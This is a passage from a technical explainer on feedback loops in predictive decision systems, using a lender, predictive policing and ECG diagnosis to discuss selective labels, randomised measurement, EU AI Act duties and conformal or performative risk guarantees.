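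Kozodoi and colleagues measured the effects of biased training data and biased evaluation data separately in a simulation, where they knew whether every applicant would have repaid. Training on approved applicants instead of on everyone raised the default rate among the people the model would accept by about six percentage points. Testing on approved applicants made that default rate look like 1.4% when it was really 21%, an error more than three times as large as the increase from biased training data.

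They propose adding refused applicants to the test set and drawing their outcomes at random, using the default risk that an existing model gives each of them. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. But our lender's model gives its refused applicants an average risk of 40%. If the lender used those estimates, the method would produce about 160 defaults among them and confirm the wrong figure of 19%. Adding refused applicants to the test set doesn't correct wrong risk estimates for them, so the lender would need estimates from a source that doesn't share the error.

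#### When tests improve as the model gets worse

Retraining can make a shared error grow while the test results improve. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves this with an artificial case in which nobody reacts to the model and every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has the feature x = 1, and the rest have x = −1. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ can't be negative, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is at least 50%.

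With any θ above zero, the lender approves only the people with x = 1. They all repay, so each refit raises θ as high as the developer allows. At θ = 3, the model gives approved applicants a 95% chance of repaying and refused applicants 5%. Its average loss on the lender's records is 0.05, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives everyone 50%. Over all applicants, its loss is 2.75, about four times that of the 50% model. The case is contrived because this model can't rate one group higher without rating the other lower. But it shows that steady improvement on logged data is no evidence that a model is improving for everyone.

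A medical study found a similar gap with real patients. Doctors use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to look for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Confirming it requires an invasive test, so only the patients doctors choose to test have firm diagnoses. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG models on tested patients. They counted surgery or a stent to restore blood flow as a sign of the disease. The models' AUCs were between 0.74 and 0.77 among tested patients, but between 0.38 and 0.48 among untested patients, worse than guessing.

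Their explanation is that some forms of the disease don't show on an ECG. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal ECGs, and 100 of them have one of these forms. Doctors test 90 of the 100 because of their symptoms, but only 90 of the other 900. Half of the tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore ill, compared with about 1% of the untested ones. Now suppose 40% of patients with abnormal ECGs are ill, and doctors test nearly all of them whatever their symptoms. A model fitted to the tested patients will predict a higher risk for patients with normal ECGs than for those with abnormal ones, and any test set drawn from the same patients will show the same pattern.

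The comparison has a weakness because Schubert and colleagues had to use serious heart problems within 30 days as a substitute for a diagnosis in untested patients. Not every missed case leads to such a problem, and some of these problems have other causes, so part of the drop may come from the change of outcome. However, models trained on forms of the disease that do show on an ECG reached AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among untested patients, which supports the explanation. The doctors chose whom to test without these models, so the study doesn't involve a feedback loop. A hospital that used such a model to help choose patients for testing, and then retrained it on the results, would create one.

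## Measuring and weakening a loop in operation

The strongest ways to measure a feedback loop are often the hardest to justify. For example, a hospital could find out how its ECG model performs on patients whom doctors don't normally test by testing a random sample of them. No other method would give such a clear answer, but the test is invasive, and most of these patients would bear its risks without benefiting.

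### Five ways to measure a loop

The table runs from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Method | Loops it can detect | Main cost | When it is unethical or unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decisions for a small share of cases | retraining, outcome, feature, individual | bad decisions made on purpose | when a wrong decision does serious or lasting harm |
| A group kept outside the system | the same four, and sampling if the group is a whole area | the group misses any benefit | when staff already know that the system helps |
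| Staggered roll-out | all five, if it lasts long enough | delay, and few areas to compare | when the order puts a protected group at a disadvantage |
| Follow-up of the same people | sampling, individual, feature | years of tracking | when the organisation has no legal basis for using the records |
| Statistical adjustment of logs | retraining, outcome and feature, under assumptions that the logs can't confirm | analysts' time | when it requires sensitive data that the organisation may not use |

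When decisions are made at random, a later difference between the groups is either an effect of the decision or sampling error. Suppose the lender approves half of its borderline applicants at random. A year later, it can compare the two halves' credit scores to look for a feature loop, and their incomes to look for an individual loop. To detect an outcome loop, it would randomise the interest rate instead. These experiments provide no information about people who never apply.

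A hold-out group consists of people whose cases an organisation handles without the model, for instance by its old rules. Comparing them with everyone else measures the effect of the whole system. Fybish and Susnjak warn of ethical problems when members of the group miss a treatment the model would have recommended. In the earlier sepsis example, treatment prevented 40 cases of dangerously low blood pressure among 100 high-risk patients. Holding out 100 such patients would leave 40 of them to develop it, which a hospital could defend only while nobody knew whether the alerts helped.

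In a staggered roll-out, the organisation introduces the system in some areas before others, ideally in random order. This suits sampling loops, because word of mouth travels mostly within an area. If fewer farmers apply in the districts that have the model, and nothing changes elsewhere, the model is the likely cause. But neighbours share weather and employers, so 20 districts with 1,000 applicants each provide much less evidence than 20,000 unrelated people would. The roll-out also has to be slow. If the lender added five of the 20 districts every three months, all of them would have the model after nine months, and none would be left for comparison when the first one-year loans came due.

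Following the same people can show whether they have changed or others have replaced them, but it can't show why. People also drop out. Suppose the lender tries to follow 600 applicants, 400 respond, and 60 of those respondents are short of money. That is 15% of those who responded, but the true share among all 600 could be anywhere from 10% to 43%.

Adjusting the logs is cheapest because it requires no new decisions, but it depends on the same untestable assumptions as reweighting.

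### A random sample of refused applicants

In the earlier example, the lender refused 400 of 1,000 applicants. Its model predicted that 40% of them would default, but the true figure was 20%. Suppose the lender now picks 100 of the 400 at random and lends each $5,000.

If 20 of them default, the lender's estimate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 28%, which rules out the model's 40%. Adding the 30 defaults among the 600 approved applicants gives an overall default rate of between 8% and 14%. With the loan files alone, the lender could only narrow that rate to between 3% and 43%.

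The sample leads to 20 extra defaults. If the lender recovers nothing from defaulters and earns 500 dollars on each repaid loan, it loses 100,000 dollars and earns 40,000, for a net cost of 60,000. The lender should budget for more because it can't know in advance that its model is wrong. If 40% did default, the net cost would be 170,000 dollars.

Halving the error margin takes four times as many loans, so a margin of 4 points instead of 8 would require 400 loans and cause about 80 defaults. A sample of 25 would cause only five defaults, but its margin of 16 points would barely exclude the model's figure. Default rates are even harder to estimate for small groups. If 100 of the 400 refused applicants are as reliable as the lender's customers, about 25 of them will be in the sample of 100. One default among those 25 would be consistent with a true default rate anywhere from almost zero to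 20%.

The borrowers who default also end up with debts and worse credit scores. The lender could reduce this harm by offering smaller loans or by not reporting these defaults to the credit bureau, but either would change what it measures. A smaller loan is easier to repay, and an unreported default doesn't affect the credit score, which would hide the feature loop.

The law may also limit the experiment. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay it. A lender there could probably randomise only among applicants who pass that assessment. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives refused applicants a right to know the specific reasons, which makes it awkward to refuse qualified people by lottery.

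### Estimating sensitivity to deployment

A lender may also want to know how much a small change to its current model will change the next one. In the earlier example with a single prediction p for the whole high-risk group, the default rate was 0.10 + p/3, so this sensitivity was 1/3. Hardt's method estimates the sensitivity from three successive models, but fails if a recession begins between rounds. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, avoid that problem by comparing slightly different models at the same time, so that a recession would affect them all.

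The lender uses its current model for most borrowers. For each parameter, it also sets aside a small group of borrowers and applies a version of the model with only that parameter changed. Differences between the groups' data show how much more or less likely each kind of record becomes as a parameter changes. Gao and colleagues call this pattern the distributional score (no relation to a credit score) and fit a statistical model to it. Combining the estimated score with the slope and curvature of the loss gives the sensitivity of the next fitted model.

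Suppose the lender prices one group of 1,000 borrowers as if their risk were 15% and another group of 1,000 as if it were 18%, and their true default rates turn out to be 15% and 16%. The standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points, larger than the 1-point difference, so the lender would learn almost nothing from the experiment.

If the lender used 10% and 20% instead, the default rates would be 13.3% and 16.7%, and the standard error of the sensitivity would fall from about 0.5 to 0.16. But a wide gap gives only the average sensitivity between the two prices, which can mislead if people respond more strongly at one end. Gao and colleagues' error bound reflects this trade-off, since one of its terms falls as the gap widens and another rises.

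The sensitivity also determines how errors carry over. A lender that overestimates risk by chance in one round sets prices that change the next round's data. With a single parameter, the variance of the estimate follows

Vₜ₊₁ = g²Vₜ + Σ,

where g is the sensitivity and Σ is the variance from the current round's sample, held constant here. In the long run, the variance settles at Σ/(1 − g²). With g = 1/3, the standard error is only 6% larger than an analyst would get by treating each round separately. With g = 0.57, it is 22% larger.

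Gao and colleagues tested this in a simulated loan market, where higher interest rates drive away low-risk borrowers. They ran the simulation 10,000 times with a sensitivity of about 0.57. Intervals meant to contain the correct value for a round 95% of the time did so only 89% of the time when they ignored inherited error, and 95% of the time with the full method. When the sensitivity was below 0.01, both methods did equally well. Feedback was also weak in the two other tests, one with simulated student outcomes and one with a system that chose between two modes of a language model. None of the experiments measured a loop among real people.

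The method's assumptions exclude many of the loops a lender might have. Like the basic theory of performative prediction, it requires a strongly convex loss, which excludes most neural networks, and data that depend only on the current model, which excludes any individual loop with lasting effects. Records within a round must be independent, so friends cannot influence each other's applications. The likelihood of every possible record must also change smoothly with the model. A strict approval cut-off violates this requirement because a tiny change in the model can turn a recorded outcome into a missing one.

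Confidence intervals for the stable model also require a loop weak enough for retraining to converge. The number of groups needed is another obstacle, since a model with 50 parameters requires 50 extra groups in each round.

### Correcting police records

Ensign and colleagues break the loop in their urn model by filtering the records before they reach the software, so a police department can use the method without access to the software's internal workings.

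Suppose an officer visits the first of two areas with probability x and the second with probability 1 − x. When the officer discovers a crime, someone draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new record only if that ball belongs to the other area. A discovery in the first area therefore enters the data with probability 1 − x, and one in the second with probability x. On average, the data gain c₁x(1 − x) records from the first area and c₂(1 − x)x from the second each day, where c₁ and c₂ are the crime rates. Because x(1 − x) is the same for both, new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates.

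For example, suppose 90% of patrols go to the first area, and 10% of visits to either area turn up a crime. Over 1,000 days, the officer discovers 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The filter keeps a tenth of the 90 and nine-tenths of the 10, which leaves nine from each.

That throws away 82 of the 100 records. A department can keep them all by dividing each area's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 and 10/0.1, or 100 for both. Ensign and colleagues note that this is a standard estimator for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled.

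Unlike the simple filter, the weighted version works with more than two areas. If three areas with equal crime get 50%, 30% and 20% of patrols, the simple filter keeps records in the ratio 25 : 21 : 16 instead of equal numbers. Dividing each area's discoveries by its patrol share gives the right ratio. But each discovery in an area that gets one patrol in a thousand then has a weight of 1,000, so a single crime can change the estimate a great deal.

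Residents' reports don't depend on patrols, so the filter should apply only to discoveries. Ensign and colleagues also give extra weight to reports from the area that the officer didn't visit. On average, either change alone produces the right ratio, and using both overcorrects slightly. With their Oakland crime rates and equal weights on reports and discoveries, using both would give the first area about 55% of patrols instead of its fair share of 56.7%.

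They tested the correction in 1,000 simulated runs of 1,000 days each. The split appeared to settle at the true ratio instead of drifting towards a single area, as it had without the correction. This held even when they paired the area that started with 609 recorded incidents with one that had only seven.

Next, they applied the filter to PredPol's algorithm, retraining it each simulated day on the previous 180 days of data. In 300 one-year runs, the unfiltered predictions fluctuated wildly and didn't settle at the correct ratio. The filtered predictions stayed around that ratio, though with a lot of noise.

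These tests assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search twice as many people in one area, the corrected data will still show too much crime there. The correction also doesn't account for crimes that patrols prevent. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail if reports and discoveries don't match the true crime rates.

### Remedies for the lender's loops

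The lender can weaken its retraining loop by continuing to approve some applicants at random, which is a form of exploration. The chance of approval can differ between groups. Suppose 200 of the 400 refused applicants are just below the cut-off, and the lender approves a quarter of them and one in 20 of the rest. Of the 50 loans to the first group, five default. Of the ten loans to the second, three default. Each record from the first group then counts four times and each from the second 20 times, so the estimated default rate for all 400 is (5 × 4 + 3 × 20) / 400, or 20%.

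This sample has eight defaults instead of 20, but its standard error is about 7.5 points instead of 4, mostly because of the ten riskiest loans. The standard error is only about 4 points for applicants just below the cut-off, who are the people a small change in the rule would affect. Exploration does much less harm on a video platform, where a bad choice wastes a few seconds of someone's time.

For a sampling loop, the lender can set a retention target for each group and investigate when a group falls below it. In the earlier retention example, a group settled at 5,000 members when 80% stayed each round. If retention fell to 70%, the group would eventually shrink to 3,333, but it would still have 4,500 members after the first round. With a retention target, the lender would therefore notice the problem before most of the decline.

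The lender could meet such a target by advertising to farmers and then refusing them, so it should also check how accurately it predicts their repayments. It shouldn't aim to retain people whom another loan would harm.

Outcome loops require a causal model of the decision's effect. The lender records the interest rate along with the borrower's features and estimates how likely she is to default at each rate. Suppose it randomly selects 500 of its 1,000 high-risk borrowers to receive the ordinary rate and charges the other 500 the higher rate. If 50 of the first group default and 75 of the second, the higher interest rate raises the default rate by five percentage points, with a standard error of about two points.

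This experiment may pay for itself, since the surcharge in the earlier example cost the lender more in extra defaults than it brought in. The lender can then train its next model to predict defaults at the ordinary interest rate, so that defaults caused by the surcharge no longer raise its risk estimates.

Sepsis alerts are meant to change outcomes, so a hospital shouldn't try to stop them from doing so. It needs to record which patients received treatment and predict what the risk would be without treatment.

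Feature loops that involve strategic behaviour may require a model of how people respond. Fybish and Susnjak describe methods that predict people's reactions to a new rule by estimating what they gain from changing their features and how much effort or money the change takes. Opening a credit line and leaving it unused takes little of either, for example, so the lender should expect applicants to do so if it improves their chances of getting a loan. Individual loops are harder to repair through data. If unaffordable loans are making borrowers poorer, the lender has to change the loans.

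### How few remedies face repeated retraining

A remedy that works at first may fail after several updates. Stoecker and colleagues cite simulations in which methods initially reduced bias but stopped doing so in the long run. Of the 24 studies in their review, 14 used only simulations, seven only live users, and three both.

There is little evidence for any one remedy. Five of the studies tested reweighting, two of them with live users, and only one tested resampling. Of the ten studies with live users, only three measured fairness. The others measured performance, such as how often people clicked, which can improve while a platform neglects a small group.

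The review covered two main databases and a preprint archive, so it probably missed some studies. But most tests of recommenders don't involve updating the model, so a lender that adopts a published remedy should keep measuring the loop after each retraining.

### Legal duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with appropriate measures.

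This duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as judging people's creditworthiness. For AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

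Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read Article 15(4) as applying to online learning, in which a model updates continuously. A frozen model can still have a sampling or feature loop that makes it less accurate. They argue that its provider may have to address this under Article 15(1), which requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. A model that the lender refits once a year falls between the two cases, so the lender would be unwise to assume that Article 15(4) doesn't cover it.

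The Act doesn't specify which remedies are sufficient. Technical standards should eventually provide more detail, but they are late, which is one reason for the postponement. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act accepts some remaining risk, so it doesn't require a provider to remove every loop.

The 2026 regulation also makes loops easier to measure. It lets companies that build or use high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. Without such data, a lender may be unable to tell which groups have stopped applying.

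Medical-device rules also cover planned changes to a model. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration can authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. If the plan allows retraining on hospital records, it should also specify test data that the device's alerts haven't affected.

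## Restating a safety guarantee for each kind of loop

A lender that refits its model every year has to state which model, which people and which loan terms its safety guarantee covers. A statistical guarantee usually has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most α, for data from the distribution D", or

P(R ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the risk R is the average loss over cases drawn from D. Suppose the lender counts a loss of 1 for each applicant it approves who then defaults, and 0 for everyone else. In a random sample of 4,600 past applicants, the average loss is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a confidence width of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), which is 2 percentage points here for δ = 5%. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the risk is at most 7%.

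The remaining 5% covers only bad luck in drawing the sample. It doesn't cover the chance that next year's applicants come from a different distribution, as they do when there is a feedback loop.

For the lender, D results from a chain of four factors:

p(i) · p(θ | i) · p(x | θ) · p(y | θ, d).

They describe who applies, what traits those people have, what the lender measures about them, and how their cases turn out given their traits and the lender's decision. The guarantee also requires that the records come from D and that the model in use is the one the lender tested. The table shows which premise each kind of loop breaks first.

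| Loop | Premise it breaks | What survives | What the lender must add | When the guarantee lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the same mix of people applies | separate bounds for each group, if its members are still alike | a limit on each group's share | a share leaves its limits |
| Individual | people's real traits stay the same | the relation of traits to features and outcomes | a bound on how fast traits change, added up over the years | the accumulated change uses up the safety margin |
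| Feature | the same traits produce the same features | estimates from measures that the decision can't shift | a bound on how far scores move without a change in ability | repayment at a given score leaves its range |
| Outcome | people with the same traits repay as often as before | bounds for loan terms already tested | outcomes for each set of terms, or a margin for reactions | the terms or the cut-off move further than the margin allows |
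| Retraining | the records represent the people concerned, and the model is unchanged | the old model's guarantee, while that model stays in use | random approvals, and a new calibration for each model | the lender updates the model |

### When the mix of people changes

Under a conformal guarantee, a predicted range includes the true outcome with a certain probability, called its coverage. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) that a change in the data lowers coverage by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. By the same reasoning, for any loss between 0 and 1, the change raises the risk, or expected loss, by at most that distance.

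In Pagan and colleagues' sampling simulation, one group's share of users fell from 50.4% to 8.9%. If the mix of people within each group had stayed the same, the distance between the original and final user populations would be 41.5 percentage points. A guarantee of at most 5% would then weaken to at most 46.5%, which is nearly useless.

The bound is so loose because it allows for everyone in the added share being a failure. When only the mix has changed, a tighter bound is possible. In the worst case, all the original failures were in the group that grew. That group made up 49.6% of users, so its risk was at most 5%/0.496, or 10.1%. It now makes up 91.1%, so the overall risk is at most 9.2%.

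A separate bound for each group is better still. Suppose the risk is at most 8% in the growing group and 2% in the shrinking one. The overall risk starts at about 5% and rises to 7.5%, which breaks an overall guarantee of 5%. But both separate guarantees hold, and no mix of the two groups can raise the overall risk above 8%.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that an overall error bound of α guarantees only a bound of α/p for a group that makes up a share p of the total. They study AI agents that send requests to other software, such as a payment with an account number and an amount. About 12% of all fields determined where an action goes. An overall limit of 1% would therefore allow about 8% of these fields to be wrong, and an attacker could use them to redirect the money.

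They set a separate limit for each kind of field, but this requires enough cases of each kind. With n calibration cases, the lowest limit their method can certify is 1/(n + 1). Passwords and other credentials were so rare that this minimum averaged between 7% and 64%, depending on the language model. The researchers therefore had to pool rare fields. By the same formula, our lender would need at least 19 farmers' records with no losses to certify an average risk of 5%. To be 95% confident that the farmers' risk is below 5%, it would need at least 59 such records.

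Separate bounds also rely on the loop not changing who applies within a group. It did change this in Pagan and colleagues' simulation, where only unusually interested members of the smaller group stayed. If refusals discourage most farmers, those who still apply may mainly be those who urgently need money, and a bound based on last year's farmers wouldn't cover them. The lender would have to divide farmers into finer groups or add a margin for the change.

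### Conformal methods under feedback

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a range around its next prediction. Suppose the lender predicts how many dollars each borrower will repay, and checks the predictions on 99 loans that it didn't use to fit the model. It sorts the errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is 600 dollars. A range of 600 dollars on either side of the next prediction will include the true amount with probability at least 90%.

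This works for any model, as long as the 99 old loans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 was equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. Feedback breaks exchangeability, because a model fitted to the old loans helps to decide who gets the new loan.

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) adapt the method to what they call feedback covariate shift, where earlier data influence which inputs come next but the outcome for a given input stays the same. Their main example is a protein engineer who fits a model to measured proteins, then uses it to design a new one. The new protein is likely to differ from the measured ones, so the model's errors on those are a poor guide to its error on the new one.

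The remedy is to weight each past case by the probability of its input under the new distribution divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose 80% of the lender's old loans went to people with low debts and 20% to people with high debts, and its new model will make the split 50–50. Each low-debt loan gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each high-debt loan gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. If errors above 600 dollars occur in 5% of low-debt loans and 30% of high-debt loans, they occur in 10% of the old loans but would occur in 17.5% of the new ones. The weighted method widens the range until only 10% of the new loans would fall outside it.

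The old cases helped determine the new distribution, so Fannjiang and colleagues recompute the weights for every possible outcome of the new case. To do this, they leave out one old case at a time and refit the model to the remaining old cases and the new case.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends this to many rounds, in which each new case can depend on all earlier ones. It proves that some conformal method works for any data with a joint probability density. But the general version requires knowing that density and adding up its values for every possible order of the records, and even 20 records have more than two quintillion orders. The paper's practical versions again assume that the outcome for a given input stays fixed. In simulated protein design and in tasks where a model chose which cases to label, these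 versions kept their promised coverage when existing methods did not.

A lender may also want to know how far it can safely change its policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old policy known to be safe and a new one expected to perform better. The method limits how much more likely the new policy can be than the old one to take any given action. It uses the old policy's records to estimate the risk under each limit, starting from the strictest, and stops before the estimate exceeds α. Simply choosing the loosest limit that looked safe would tend to select a policy whose risk the data happened to understate. In a molecular design task, a moderate limit even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer trials on molecules that couldn't work.

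This guarantee holds only on average. A method whose risk is 5% nine times out of ten and 55% the tenth time has an average risk of 10%, but that average doesn't protect a lender in the tenth case. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aim for the stronger guarantee that the risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. They add a margin large enough to cover the largest underestimate of risk among all the candidate policies.

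The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows, and a lender with three years of data can't fully rely on it. It also requires a fallback policy known to be safe, and it assumes that earlier decisions don't affect who arrives, which isn't true in a sampling loop.

#### The premise these methods share

All four methods require the outcome for a given input to stay the same. That is reasonable for proteins, whose properties are fixed by nature, but not for loans. If a surcharge raises the default rate among people with the same features from 10% to 15%, reweighting loans made without the surcharge can't reveal the increase, because those records don't contain the extra defaults. Many feature loops also violate this requirement. In the earlier example, extra credit lines lowered the repayment rate at a score of 650 from 90% to 86%, but a weighted method would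 still use 90% for every applicant with that score. Lost savings cause the same problem if the lender doesn't measure them.

For an outcome loop, the lender can sometimes restore the premise by treating the interest rate as part of the input. The default rate for given features and a given interest rate may stay fixed even when the lender charges the higher rate more often. Conformal policy control already has this form, because its loss depends on both the person and the action. But the old policy must have charged similar people both rates, or there will be no records to reweight.

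In a sampling loop, the lender can calculate how often a new rule would approve a given applicant, but it doesn't choose who applies. It would have to estimate how word of mouth will change next year's applicants, and the guarantee would be only as reliable as that estimate.

### Moving a cut-off in guarded steps

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) allows the decision rule to affect the data but assumes a limit on how strong that effect is. Its method adjusts a single threshold, such as the lender's cut-off for the estimated probability of repayment, where higher values are safer.

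1. Start with a cut-off so strict that the loss is zero.
2. Collect records under the current cut-off.
3. For each lower cut-off, calculate the loss it would have had on those records. Add the confidence width, and add a guard multiplied by the distance between the two cut-offs.
4. Adopt the lowest cut-off for which the total is at most α.
5. Repeat with new records, and stop when the next move would be smaller than a preset minimum.

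Suppose the lender has reached a cut-off of 0.90. It wants a risk of at most 10%, its confidence width is 2%, and it has chosen a guard of 0.3.

| New cut-off | Measured loss | Confidence width | Guard × move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4% | 2% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.80 | 5% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 6.5% | 2% | 4.5% | 13% |

The cut-off may therefore move by 0.1, to 0.80. After the move, people react, and the loss at 0.80 might be 7% on the new records instead of the 5% estimated from the old ones. If the loss at 0.78 were 7.4% on the new records, the total would be 7.4% + 2% + 0.6%, or 10%, so the next move could be only 0.02.

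The proof splits the loss at the new cut-off into two parts. The first is the loss if nobody reacted, which the old records measure to within the confidence width. The second is the change in that loss when people react. If the guard is at least as large as the true sensitivity (the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the cut-off), then this change is at most guard × move.

The procedure also has to be right in every round, so it divides δ by the maximum number of rounds. With 2,000 records and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of 3.0 percentage points for one round, or 4.6 points if the lender has to allow for up to 100 rounds. Li and colleagues use sharper inequalities in practice.

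#### Where the guard comes from

The true sensitivity is usually unknown, so Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough guard. A lending model in Mahrous and Di Pietro shows how a lender might do this. In the model, getting a loan changes a person's probability of default by a fixed amount, and moving the cut-off affects only the people whose decision changes. The sensitivity is then at most the effect of a loan multiplied by the highest density of applicants along the scale.

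Suppose a loan raises the probability of default by 10 percentage points, perhaps because it adds to the borrower's debts. Suppose also that no more than 3% of applicants fall within any interval of 0.01 on the scale. The density is then at most 3, so the sensitivity is at most 0.1 × 3, or 0.3. Moving the cut-off from 0.90 to 0.80 changes the decision for at most 30% of applicants and adds at most three percentage points to the loss.

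If the effect of a loan is really 20 points, the sensitivity could be 0.6, and the loss after the move could reach 5% + 2% + 6%, or 13%. The lender would learn of the mistake only from the next round's records, which for one-year loans arrive a year later. A lender should therefore measure the sensitivity in a small experiment before relying on it.

Selective labels are another obstacle in step 3. Li and colleagues assume that the records include everyone's outcome, but our lender has no outcomes for applicants with an estimate between 0.80 and 0.90 because it has refused them all. It would first have to approve some of these applicants at random.

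#### The credit experiment

Li and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of about 150,000 people, of whom about 10,000 had fallen seriously behind on a debt. They used a subset in which nearly half the people had done so, and simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this would get them approved automatically. The limit on risk was 30%, each round had 2,000 records, and δ was 10%.

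They calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. With guards at or above that figure, the final risk stayed below 30%, as the theorem requires. Guards of 0.5 to 1 also kept it below 30%, which suggests that the calculated sensitivity was too high. Overestimating the sensitivity lengthens the process, because a larger guard makes each move smaller.

Another experiment controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses instead of the overall average. This required a guard ten times the sensitivity, because a shift concentrated in the worst tenth of cases changes their average ten times as much as it changes the overall average.

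The simulated applicants changed only their predicted risk, not whether they fell behind on their debts. The experiment therefore tests a feature loop. It provides no evidence about how well the method handles an outcome loop, although the theorem covers both.

### When a loop is too strong

A guard doesn't help if reactions are so strong that a small error in the model leads to a very different future. Mahrous and Di Pietro study this problem for a lender or other user that keeps retraining its model until it is stable and wants a conformal guarantee at that point. They prove that if the sensitivity is 1 or more, no method can guarantee both the promised coverage and an informative prediction in every possible environment.

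The proof compares two worlds. In one, the default rate is always slightly above the model's prediction, for example by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 99%. In the other, it is always one point below, down to a minimum of 1%. For any given prediction, the two worlds produce nearly the same data, but retraining drives the prediction up to 99% in one and down to 1% in the other. The gap could be too small for the lender to tell which world it is in, however many records it has. The only prediction that is safe in both worlds is that the person will either repay or default.

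When the sensitivity L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. That is about 2 times as much for a sensitivity of 0.3, 4 times for 0.5, and 100 times for 0.9. These are worst-case results, and a lender that knows well how its borrowers react may do better. The critical value of 1 also depends on how one measures the distance between models. For example, a lender that expressed its cut-off in percentage points instead of fractions would get a sensitivity 100 times smaller without making the loop any weaker.

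### Effects that build up over time

Like the basic theory of performative prediction, Performative Risk Control assumes that the data depend only on the current rule. An individual loop with lasting effects violates this assumption.

Suppose the lender settles on a cut-off of 0.80 with a true risk of 8%. Each year, some borrowers default, lose their savings and apply again in a weaker position, which adds one percentage point to the risk. The risk rises from 8% in the first year to 10% in the third and 11% in the fourth. The cut-off hasn't moved, so guard × move is zero throughout, yet the guarantee of 10% fails in the fourth year. The procedure can't correct this by itself, since it only lowers the cut-off or leaves it unchanged.

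Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, do allow for memory, with the next round's data depending on both the current model and the previous round's data. They derive generalisation bounds for cases where the sample, the population or both react to predictions. These bounds limit how much worse a model can perform on the whole population than on its sample.

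The part of the bound that comes from reactions within the sample is proportional to

1 + k + k² + … + kᵀ⁻¹

after T rounds, where k combines how strongly people react with how strongly the fitted model responds to changed data. If k is 0.5, this sum never exceeds 2. If k is 1.5, it is 1 after one round, about 13 after five and about 113 after ten. A guarantee that is useful for the first model can therefore become meaningless after a few updates.

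These bounds are based on the worst case, in which everyone in the sample acts as the model predicts and everyone else does the opposite. In that case, a lender that tested a new model in one town might see excellent results there and poor results in the rest of the state.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate a bound with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3%). The researchers treated these changes as reactions to a model that assigns job training. With 95% confidence, the model's average logarithmic loss on the population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3, and reactions accounted for 0.29 of that.

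This is a large allowance. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a logarithmic loss of 0.69, so a model with a loss of 0.4 on the sample could be no better than a coin toss on the population. The researchers had no record of real predictions, so the 3% may include changes that no model caused. They describe the exercise as only an illustration.

Their results lead to the unusual advice that a developer should use the first model, fitted before anyone has reacted, because it has the tightest guarantee, and use later rounds of data to estimate how many people react. But a tighter guarantee doesn't make a model more accurate. A lender that kept its first model through a recession would have a good bound on the effects of feedback but a poor estimate of defaults. The theory also requires a strongly convex loss.

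### A new model needs a new guarantee

A proof about one model doesn't cover its successor, even if the developer produces both in the same way. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses this problem for automatic controllers that engineers update between episodes of operation. An error limit calibrated under one controller isn't valid for the next, because the new controller makes the machine follow different paths. The paper adds an offset to the limit, based on an assumed bound on how much changing the controller can raise the error.

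In the earlier conformal example, the lender's range was 600 dollars on either side of the prediction. If the lender could show that switching to the next model raises no error by more than 100 dollars, including the effect of people's reactions, a range of 700 dollars would be valid for that model. After five such updates without a new calibration, the range would be 1,100 dollars. The lender can postpone calibrating again, but will eventually have to because the range keeps widening.

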